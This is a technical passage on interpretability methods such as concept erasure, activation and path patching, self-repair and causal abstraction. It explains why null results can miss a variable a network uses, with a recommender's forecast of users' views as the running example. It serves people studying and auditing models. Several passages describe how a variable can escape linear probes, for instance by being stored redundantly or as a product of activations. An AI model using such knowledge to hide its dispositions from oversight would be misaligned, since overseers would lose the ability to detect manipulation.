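Erasing coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's last layer lowered its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. The clearest null result was for the beginnings of phrases. A linear probe could identify them with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing them left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above its original 94.0%. The experimenters concluded that this part of the model does not use phrase boundaries.

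A null result at one layer doesn't show that erasure would have no effect at other layers. In a version of the experiment where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers. Later layers can also rebuild information erased from an earlier one. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn, and probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy.

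Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduced, deals with this by erasing the concept at every layer. It fits each eraser on activations that the earlier erasers have changed, so it also removes linear traces that reappear. Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions at every layer left the error at 0.69.

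### Refitting the probe

Many studies stop after removing one direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked whether this removes the information at all. Jiang trained small networks of five kinds (a transformer and four recurrent designs) on three tasks that required keeping track of something while reading a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even (the parity), how deeply brackets were nested, and the result of a chain of permutations. With four training runs for each kind of network on each task, there were 60 networks.

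For each network, Jiang removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the edited activations. In the first layer of the transformers trained on brackets, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the removal. In the last layer of a recurrent design called Mamba, trained on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. The new probes did equally well when Jiang removed every direction that a probe used instead of only one.

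Jiang explains this with an example in which a layer stores a variable $y$, equal to 1 or −1, twice:

$$h=(y,\,y).$$

Suppose the probe happens to read the first number, so that $\hat w=(1,0)$. Removing this direction gives

$$h'=(y,y)-y\,(1,0)=(0,\,y).$$

The old probe now receives only zeros, while a new probe reads $y$ perfectly from the second number. The network's performance collapses if the later layers read the first number and is unchanged if they read the second. Either way, $y$ is still in the layer. A second round of iterative projection would remove the remaining copy and leave $(0,0)$. LEACE would remove both copies in one step, because the two averages, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, differ along the line that contains both copies.

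Jiang concludes that neither a large drop nor a drop of zero shows whether the network needed the variable. For the question of manipulation, however, a drop is more informative than a zero. If removing one copy of the forecast changes the ranking, and removing comparable random directions does not, then the network was using that copy, whether or not the other copy would have been enough. If the ranking doesn't change, the network may still have used another copy.

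Jiang then erased the variable by iterative projection and measured the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance. On the parity and permutation tasks, removing one direction had reduced that accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made the variables look unused. Iterative erasure reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of network and task, while erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. In those nine combinations, the networks relied on the variables for most of their accuracy above chance. Two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, lost 71% and 89% of theirs on parity, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% when random subspaces were erased.

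The figures for the pretrained models are rough. The losses varied widely between training runs, and only 4 of the 16 erasures brought the probe down to chance before reaching the limit of 256 directions. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions from Pythia, a third of the layer, was enough to cause a loss of 0.418. But incomplete erasure would tend to make the losses too small, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the zero losses from erasing a single direction were misleading.

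Choosing the layer with the best probe can also produce a false null. On the bracket task, Mamba-130M's probe was most accurate at the last of its 24 layers, where removing the probe's direction reduced performance by 0.67 percentage points. The same edit four layers earlier reduced it by 46.3 points.

One of the small Mamba networks shows that even a refitted probe can miss a variable that survives erasure. Erasing parity from the network's last layer took only 23 directions. A new linear probe then scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network's accuracy did not fall. Parity was the answer the network had to give, and no layers remained that could recompute it, so it must have survived in a form that the new probe missed. By the standards of amnesic probing, this would still count as a clean null result.

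### A variable that a network represents but does not act on

Some recent studies conclude that a network represents a variable but makes little use of it. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) studied prosody, the pitch, timing and loudness of speech, in four language models that accept audio. In one test, the recordings differed in whether intonation made them a question or a statement. In others, they differed in emotion, such as happy or sad. Peng and Nuchged compared each model's answers when it was given a written transcript, a transcript that also stated the intonation or emotion, or the audio. They then calculated how much of the improvement from the written cue also occurred with the audio.

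In seven of eleven combinations of model and test, the internal activations encoded the right category, but the audio improved results much less than the written cue did. The audio produced between 30% and 59% of the written cue's improvement in six of these combinations, and 0% in the seventh. The model DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every clip, although a linear probe could separate questions from statements perfectly.

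The evidence supports the claim that these models make less use of prosody than of a written cue, but it does not show that they ignore prosody. The audio improved the answers in six of the seven cases. Even DeSTA2.5-Audio's 0% reflects only the model's top answer. The model might still have given "question" a higher probability for clips that sounded like questions, and in a recommender a shift like that could reorder two items with nearly equal scores.

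Peng and Nuchged also added the average difference between two categories to the activations at a late layer and, in a separate test, replaced the activations with those from a recording of the opposite category. Both edits moved the answer probabilities in the expected direction, including in DeSTA2.5-Audio. This shows that the representation can affect the answer but, as they acknowledge, not how much the unedited model uses it. To find that out, one would have to erase the prosody and see whether the probabilities changed. A strong representation that can affect the output is not reassuring to someone worried about a disposition, since different inputs or a little more training might bring it into use.

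### When erasure removes too much

Concept erasure can also make an unused variable look important by damaging other information. If a recommender's forecast correlates with the newspaper an article came from, erasing the forecast may also remove some information about the newspaper, and that loss alone may change the ranking.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment with three erasers. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the average activations for each value of a variable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single such projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as many rounds of iterative projection and disturbed the rest of the representation space less. The table gives BERT's word-prediction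 accuracy, which was 94.12% before erasure. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role in its sentence.

| Eraser | Dependency labels erased | Same number of random projections | Coarse parts of speech erased | Same number of random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.74 | 4.67 | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.87 | 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

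Erasing dependency labels with iterative projection seems to ruin the model, but 779 random projections damage it even more. Elazar and colleagues would not take such a result as evidence that the model uses the property. Nor is it evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because an edit that destroys nearly everything hides the effect of removing one property. Erasing the labels with LEACE lowered performance by about 7 percentage points, compared with less than half a point for random projections.

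Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This should restore performance if the eraser removed only the labels. Accuracy returned to 96.6% after LEACE but only to 87.1% after iterative projection, so iterative projection must have removed other useful information.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned the two requirements into scores. Completeness measures how thoroughly an edit changes the target variable, and selectivity how little it changes others. (Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for something else, the gap between a probe's scores on the real and control tasks.) Both scores depend on validation probes, which the experimenters train separately from any probe used to make the edit. For the removal of a variable with $k$ values, completeness is

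$$c=1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,P^*),$$

where $\hat P$ is the validation probe's prediction after the edit, $P^*$ gives every value the same probability, and $\delta$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Suppose that after an erasure the probe still gives one of two forecasts a probability of 0.8. The distance from an even split is 0.3, so completeness is $1-2\times0.3=0.4$. Selectivity is 1 minus the change in a probe's prediction for some other variable, as a share of the largest change possible. If the edit moved a newspaper probe from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity would be $1-0.2/0.9$, or about 0.78. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here about 0.53. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, and the harmonic mean keeps its reliability low as well.

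Canby and colleagues found a trade-off between completeness and selectivity on BERT, where no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that removed a property were much less reliable than methods that replaced its value with another. This is a reason to switch the recommender's forecast from −1 to 1 instead of deleting it, which also fits the definition of dependence more closely. Newer methods may do better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its replacement method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Like any probe result, these scores are limited because a validation probe can confirm a change only in encodings it can decode.

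A null result depends mainly on whether the edit removes the forecast completely, because any part left behind may still affect the decision. Poor selectivity matters less than it does for a positive result. If an edit removes the forecast and much else, and the ranking still doesn't change, that is usually stronger evidence than a null result from a narrower edit. The exception is when the extra damage happens to offset the effect of losing the forecast.

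### The checks a null result must pass

Researchers often leave the assumption of completeness unstated. Lin and Liu (2026) list it in *Position* among the assumptions behind probing with ablation, along with the assumption that the representation is concentrated in a small part of the network. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section setting out such assumptions. The sample was small and they chose it deliberately, so it cannot show how common the omission is.

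The easiest check is to refit the probe on the edited activations and test it on new inputs. If the refitted probe can still predict the variable, a null result doesn't show whether the network uses it. Researchers should repeat this check within groups of inputs and at later layers, where the variable may reappear.

Random controls need to match the edit in the number of directions removed and in how much the activations vary along them. In Mamba-130M, the direction that Jiang's probe found for parity carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% loss from removing it was uninformative. Iterative erasure at the same layer removed most of the model's accuracy. If random edits of the same size also do great harm, the test is not specific enough to support a null result. An edit that does no harm needs a comparison too. Researchers can use the same method at the same layer to erase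 a variable that the network certainly uses, such as the topic of an article, and confirm that the ranking changes.

The last check is to train nonlinear probes on the erased activations, with control tasks to show how much the probes can memorise. If they recover the variable, the later layers may be able to do so too. If they fail, the result covers only the kinds of probe the researchers tried. Jiang notes that earlier work on nonlinear erasure blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but found that the protection did not extend to others. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can hide a variable from every nonlinear probe while keeping the rest of the activations useful, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a network could store the variable in encrypted form, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce that. But a network can easily learn to encode a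 variable as the product of two activations, which is enough to hide it from a linear probe. A report of a null result should therefore state which probes failed, how large they were and how much data they were trained on.

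## What does a near-zero effect from activation or path patching show?

In activation patching, researchers run the network on a second input with a different forecast $z$ and copy some of the resulting activations into a run on the first input. Concept erasure removes a variable only in the forms that a given kind of probe can read, but patching needs no probe and carries over everything the copied activations encode, including a product of two activations that a linear probe would miss. If the output barely changes, replacing those activations alone was not enough to change it substantially for that pair of inputs. The network may still use the forecast, because other components may also carry it or compensate for the change.

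### How to patch an activation

For the recommender, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input with different values of $z$, such as two clips about the same election that would shift the same user's views in opposite directions.
2. Run the network on both inputs and save the activations.
3. Run it on the base input again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved value from the source input, and let the later layers compute from there.
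4. Compare the item's score with its score in the normal run on the base input.

Ideally the two inputs would differ only in $z$. Researchers could then replace every activation at one layer, at every position in the text, with the activations from the other input, the source. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that in an ordinary transformer, with inputs of equal length, this produces exactly the source input's output. Spare copies of the information and corrections in later layers therefore cannot hide an effect, and an unchanged score would show that $z$ makes no difference to the score for that pair.

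Some questions allow such pairs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied how GPT-2 tracks the order of two names, using pairs of sentences that differed only in that order. But a recommender computes its forecast from the item and the user's history, so researchers can't change the forecast without also changing the wording, the speaker or the user. Patching the whole layer would carry those differences over too, so researchers patch only the components that seem to carry the forecast, while the rest of the network computes from the base input. This makes the test more specific to $z$, but any copy of the forecast outside the patched components keeps its old value.

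### Choices that can hide an effect

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying an activation from a run with $z=1$ into a run with $z=-1$ shows whether the new value is enough by itself to change the output, which is Weinberger's "sufficient" indirect effect. Copying from $z=-1$ into $z=1$ shows whether the output depends on the activation's original value, which is the "necessary" indirect effect.

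Researchers who only want to remove a component's contribution can replace its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on a random input (resampling). None of these methods requires a matched source input. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results when they set activations to zero in GPT-2 small. They used averages instead, because later components may rely on an activation's average as if it were a constant.

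An average removes what varies across its inputs and keeps what they have in common. If researchers averaged only over clips that push users to the right, the average would still carry a forecast of a shift to the right, and writing it into the network would leave $z$ in place. Wang and colleagues studied a behaviour that depends on a repeated name, and they avoided a similar mistake by averaging over sentences in which no name was repeated. Resampling can also understate an effect. If half of all items shift views to the right and half to the left, a random draw will match the base input's value of $z$ half the time, so the average effect will be about half of what matched pairs would show.

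How the output is measured matters just as much. A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and the difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that stop just before a recipient's name. For example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands something to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. A patch that halved the difference would leave the odds at about 6 to 1, so the model's answer would usually stay the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch still matters, because three components with that much influence would together reverse the answer. In a recommender, researchers should measure the change in an item's score and check each pair's change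 before averaging, since opposite changes cancel.

### Neurons one at a time and all together

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020, and their results show that patching components one at a time can be misleading. To study neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, which gave 2,873 prompts, and patched neurons at the profession word, singly and in groups. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming" as the next words. They replaced each head's attention weights with the weights it had when the sentence ended in "he" instead of "she".

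In GPT-2 small, the total effect of replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" averaged 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a network of the same design with random weights. Patching all the neurons at once gives the total effect by definition, but when Vig and colleagues patched them one at a time, the effects summed to only 4.0. In the largest version of GPT-2, the individual effects summed to 2.9, while patching all the neurons at once had an effect of 225.2. A researcher who patched only single neurons would have found almost no effect at most of them.

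Part of this gap may come from the measure, which was the proportional change in a ratio of probabilities. If two neurons each triple the ratio, each has an effect of 2, but together they multiply it by nine, which is an effect of 8. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was closer to the joint effect, within about 11% across the models. Patching ten well-chosen heads in GPT-2 small had as large an effect as patching all 144. Most of the other heads had little effect, and many had effects in the opposite direction.

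Later researchers kept the basic method, but many now measure differences in logits, which avoids the multiplication problem. They also patch single connections between components, and search for directions within a component instead of patching the whole component.

### Patching a path

Activation patching lets a change spread through everything that follows. Path patching restricts it to chosen connections. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to find out which attention heads influence which others. To measure how a head $h$ affects a later component $r$ directly, they proceeded as follows:

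1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the base input again. Give $h$ its value from the source input, and hold every other attention head at its value from the base input. Let the MLP blocks and the normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record what $r$ would receive as its input in this run.
4. Run the network on the base input once more, write the recorded input into $r$, and let everything after $r$ recompute normally. Compare the output with that of the unmodified run.

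Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from $h$ to $r$ that passes through another head, so a change in $h$ can reach $r$ only along the residual stream and through MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way and found a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. This one had 26 heads in seven classes. Three "name mover" heads copy a name to the output. Four earlier heads make them less likely to copy the name that occurs twice. Two other heads make the right answer less likely.

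A near-zero result rules out less when it comes from path patching than when it comes from activation patching. Suppose $h$ carries the forecast to a head $p$, which passes it on to the score. Patching only the direct path from $h$ to the score will give zero, because the procedure holds $p$ fixed. Similarly, patching only the direct path from the estimate of a user's current views to the score does not test the path that runs through the forecast. To support a claim of no effect, researchers have to test every path by which the forecast could reach the score.

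### When two components carry the same variable

For this example, let $z$ be either 0 or 1. Suppose that two components both copy it, and that the decision is 1 if at least one of the copies is 1:

$$D=\mathrm{OR}(m_1,m_2),\qquad m_1=m_2=z.$$

In a run with $z=1$, $m_1=m_2=1$ and $D=1$. Setting only $m_1$ to 0 leaves $D$ at 1 because $m_2$ is still 1, and the same happens in reverse when only $m_2$ is set to 0. A researcher who tests one component at a time will therefore find two effects of exactly zero, although $z$ completely determines the decision. Setting both copies to 0 changes $D$ to 0.

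In a run with $z=0$, setting either copy to 1 is enough to change $D$. The researcher could therefore have found the dependence by patching in the other direction. But that isn't a general remedy, as other rules show:

| Rule for $D$ | All copies at 1, one set to 0 | All copies at 0, one set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if at least one of two copies is 1 | No change | $D$ changes |
| 1 if both of two copies are 1 | $D$ changes | No change |
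| 1 if at least two of three copies are 1 | No change | No change |

With a majority of three, patching single components fails in both directions, and only patching two copies together reveals the effect.

Real networks contain similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed one MLP block at a time from GPT-2 small, the model still did the task well unless that block was the first. When they removed all the blocks after the first at once, the model could not do the task at all.

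Researchers can't test every set of components, because there are too many. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Researchers have to choose which sets to test, and Wang and colleagues found that this choice can determine the result. They first checked that their circuit could do the task with the other attention heads replaced by averages, and it produced 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a circuit can pass such a test while leaving out a redundant copy. In the OR example, $m_1$ alone reproduces the decision perfectly. So even if a circuit reproduces a recommender's ranking without any component that carries the forecast, the recommender may still use the forecast.

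To look for missing components, they removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. If the full model has spare heads that the circuit lacks, it will keep working after a removal that makes the circuit fail. When they chose the sets at random or removed a whole class of heads, the gaps between the circuit and the model were small and the circuit seemed complete. But when they built sets one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, the largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A null result from such a search supports a claim of no effect much more strongly than a null result from randomly chosen sets.

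### Backup heads and self-repair

In the OR example, both copies are active in every normal run, but some components take over a job only when another fails. Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name instead, and the heads that normally push against the right answer pushed less. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest influence after the removal and called them backup name movers.

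They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer when nothing else changes. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit actually fell.

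For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it, which should make the fall at least as large. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. Compensation on that scale makes a dependence look less than a third of its real size, so researchers who can only detect changes of 0.05 or more could miss a contribution of 0.16.

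McGrath and colleagues illustrate two ways in which removing a component can have no effect at all. Suppose that $x$ normally equals some input variable $u$, and that the output is

$$y=x+f(x,u),$$

where $f$ is the contribution of a later component. With erasure, $f=-x$, so $y$ is always 0. With self-repair, $f$ is 0 as long as $x=u$ and equals $u$ otherwise, so $y$ is always $u$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both networks. But if $u$ is the forecast, the first network's output doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second one's does.

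Researchers might try to expose the compensation by setting $x$ to 0 while holding $f$ at its normal value. In the network with self-repair, the output then falls from $u$ to 0, which shows that $x$ was supplying the output. In the network with erasure, the output changes from 0 to $-u$, even though the intact network's output never depends on $u$. To tell the two networks apart, researchers have to change $u$ itself and see whether the intact network's output changes too.

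*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes the correct word's logit was higher without the head.

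Some of the repair does not come from a backup component at all. Before computing its logits, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If $S$ is the size before the removal, $S'$ the size after it, and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct effect, then the change in the logit is

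$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

when no other component changes its output. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the residual stream shrinks so that $S/S'=1.02$. The change is $0.02\times15-1.02\times0.5=-0.21$. A 2% change in size hides more than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough one. It is strongest when researchers replace activations with zeros, which is another reason to prefer values from real inputs.

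They don't worry much about partial repair when searching for circuits, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that repair won't hide them. This reasoning is less reassuring for a claim of no effect, which has to cover weak components as well as strong ones.

Some compensation also happens without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 words and word fragments. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two contributions point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases −0.4, which means each layer partly undid what the previous one had added.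 The next layer also adjusted the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's contribution.

Replacing one layer's output therefore also changes the next layer's correction, and the two changes partly offset each other. A small effect can still be accurate, since a model can make little use of information that it erases one layer later. But the layer that erases the information reads it first and could act on it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, which many of the best-known patching studies used, so those studies may understate how much neighbouring layers offset each other in other models.

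### Effects that the patch creates

Patching can also produce an effect that the unmodified network doesn't have. So if patching a whole component has a near-zero effect, but patching a single direction inside it changes the output, the null result can be hard to interpret.

Makelov and colleagues show how it happens in a network with one input $x$ and three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x.$$

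The unit $h_1$ has no connection to the output. The unit $h_2$ is connected but is 0 on every input, which makes it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output. Suppose the base input is 1, with hidden units $(1,0,1)$, and the source input is 5, with hidden units $(5,0,5)$. Their difference is $(4,0,4)$, whose component along the direction $(1,1,0)$ is $(2,2,0)$. Patching along that direction changes the base activations to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, the same as if $h_3$ had been patched. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would leave the output unchanged, but the combined patch uses the variation in the disconnected $h_1$ to activate the dormant $h_2$.

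They found a similar case in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They applied the method to an MLP block that Wang and colleagues had not found important for the two-name task. In the table, a decrease of 100% would make the two names equally likely. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that the block's output weights ignore.

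| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

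Patching the whole block slightly helped the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses it.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test can reject a direction the network uses. In the three-unit network, the direction $(0,0,1)$ picks out $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal. But $(0,0,1)$ has a component along $(0,-1,2)$, and the output ignores changes along that direction because $2\times(-1)+2=0$. With that component removed, the same patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. By the proposed standard,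 80% of the effect of $h_3$ would be illusory.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2. In their view, identifying a direction that changes 4.2% of the answers amounts to finding nothing. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the behaviour hardly changes. For example, if a patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half. That is a fair warning about percentages, but the average logit difference in this task was about 3.5, so halving it is a substantial change.

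Their own experiments give a reason for caution about null results. They trained directions to carry information about the order of the names. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching along the learned direction produced the intended answer about 70% of the time. When they trained a direction for each attention head in that layer separately, every head scored 0%. Two of the most important heads together scored less than 20%, and the score rose as they added more. A head-by-head search with this measure would therefore have missed information that the heads carried jointly. The measure counted only changed answers, so single heads may still have affected the probabilities.

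Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute much of the disagreement to cases where patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it. When the difference between two activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, patching along $(1,1,0)$ raises the output by 4, patching along $(1,-1,0)$ lowers it by 4, and patching $h_3$ raises it by 4. These effects sum to 4, which is the effect of replacing the whole activation. A method that favors larger effects will tend to choose a part whose effect is opposed by the rest.

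In several language models, directions trained this way had larger effects than whole activations at most of the tested locations, including some where replacing the whole activation had no significant effect. Changing only the training objective, so that the directions were trained to match the whole activation's effect, removed most of the excess. A learned direction therefore doesn't overturn a null result for the whole component, but it does show that some value of the activations would change the output. An unusual input or further training might produce such a value, which is the same concern as with two paths that cancel.

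### Activations that never occur

Patching can create an activation that no input could produce, even when every number in it comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that such departures from a network's natural activations are common across many intervention methods. Some are harmless because later layers respond as they would to a natural activation. Others are "pernicious" because they make later layers behave in a way that reveals nothing about the normal computation.

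Both a false null and a false effect can arise in this way. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ always move together, so that the only natural pairs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Patching $a$ alone from the second pair into the first gives $(1,0)$, which never occurs. If the next layer computes

$$\max(0,\,a+b-1.5),$$

its output is 0 for $(0,0)$ and 0.5 for $(1,1)$. It is also 0 for $(1,0)$, so the patch seems to show that $a$ doesn't matter. If the next layer computes $\max(0,a-b)$ instead, its output is 0 on both natural pairs but 1 on the patched one, and the patch creates an effect from nothing.

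In a recommender, the forecast is probably correlated with an item's topic and tone. Copying the forecast for a partisan rant into a run on a bread recipe may create a combination that never occurred in training, and the network could respond to it arbitrarily or not at all. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing pairs of items that are alike in most other respects and by patching related activations together. They can also compare the patched activations with natural ones. If a patch lies far outside the natural range, a null result is weak evidence about what the network does with real items.

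### What a null result assumes

Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and the output measure reflects the property in question. A claim of no effect fails if other components compensate for the patch. This is a different problem from violating the second assumption, which mainly threatens claims to have found an effect.

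Researchers can check whether they have covered the relevant components by comparing their patch with a patch of the whole layer. Suppose patching the whole layer changes an item's score by 2 and patching the chosen components changes it by 0.1. The other 1.9 may come from differences in wording or topic, or from copies of the forecast that the researchers missed. Searching for sets of components with large effects, in both directions, can narrow this down. If patching the whole layer has no effect on any tested pair, missed copies are less of a concern, though the forecast's effect could still cancel against that of another difference between the inputs.

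Researchers can check for compensation by comparing the later layers' outputs with and without the patch. If the outputs are the same, those layers are not compensating. If the outputs change but the score does not, researchers should patch the changed components and the original ones together. They should also account for the final rescaling, for example by holding the scaling factor fixed.

The output measure has to match the disposition. A single item's score is the right measure for testing whether the forecast makes the recommender rank that item higher today. But it would miss a forecast that affects only how often the recommender repeats a theme over the following week. To detect that effect, researchers would have to patch the forecast and compare whole sequences of recommendations.

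## Can a high-level causal model that omits the variable show that it is unused?

A patching result covers only the components that researchers chose to patch, whereas "the forecast does not affect the decision" is a claim about the recommender's whole computation. Researchers can state such a claim by drawing a small causal model of the user's tastes, the forecast $z$ and the decision, with no arrow from the forecast to the decision. They can then intervene on the network and check whether it behaves as the model predicts. If it does, the model is a causal abstraction of the network. These tests can give good evidence for an arrow in the model but much weaker evidence that an arrow is absent, because swapping activations that the network ignores leaves the decision unchanged.

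### When a causal model fits a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the relation between a low-level model $\mathcal L$, which is the network with a variable for every neuron, and a high-level model $\mathcal H$, which has only a few variables. An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into a value of that variable. Let $\tau$ translate a complete state of the network, and let $\omega(i)$ be the high-level intervention that corresponds to the low-level intervention $i$. The high-level model is an abstraction of the network if

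$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the high-level model.

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether a network follows this model, researchers use interchange interventions, which give part of the network the value it takes on another input. Suppose the base input is two squares followed by a triangle and a pentagon, so the answer is "false". If researchers copy in the values of the neurons for the first pair from a source input whose first pair doesn't match,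 the model predicts "true", because now neither pair matches. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 6,561 combinations of base and source. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and it agreed with the model on every swap.

Trained networks rarely fit so well, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two models give the same output:

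$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[D_{\mathcal L}(b_k,s_k)=D_{\mathcal H}(b_k,s_k)\big].$$

Here $D_{\mathcal L}(b,s)$ is the network's decision on base input $b$ after a swap from source input $s$, and $D_{\mathcal H}(b,s)$ is the high-level model's decision after the corresponding swap. The bracket is 1 if the two decisions agree and 0 if they don't.

### An omitted variable and a missing arrow

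An alignment can leave some neurons without a counterpart in the high-level model, which Geiger and colleagues call marginalisation. Marginalising a variable connects its causes directly to its effects, so those connections still carry its influence.

They illustrate this with a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

$$\tfrac12\big(\max(0,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,x_2-x_1)+(x_1+x_2)\big).$$

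One neuron holds the sum $x_1+x_2$. The high-level model has no variable for the sum and simply outputs the larger number, yet it is a correct abstraction of the network. The network still uses the sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the output is $\tfrac12(2+0+8)=5$, where 8 is the sum, and setting the sum to 0 changes the output to 1.

In the same way, a model in which the item and the user's history determine the decision will fit a recommender that relies heavily on its forecast, because the network computes the forecast from the item and the history. A model that simply omits the forecast therefore makes no claim about whether the network uses it. To make that claim, the model must include $z$, align it with some subspace $S$ of the activations, and have no chain of arrows from $z$ to the decision. It then predicts that, for every base and source input,

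$$D_{\mathcal L}(b,\;S\leftarrow s)=D_{\mathcal L}(b),$$

where $S\leftarrow s$ means that $S$ takes the value it has on the source input.

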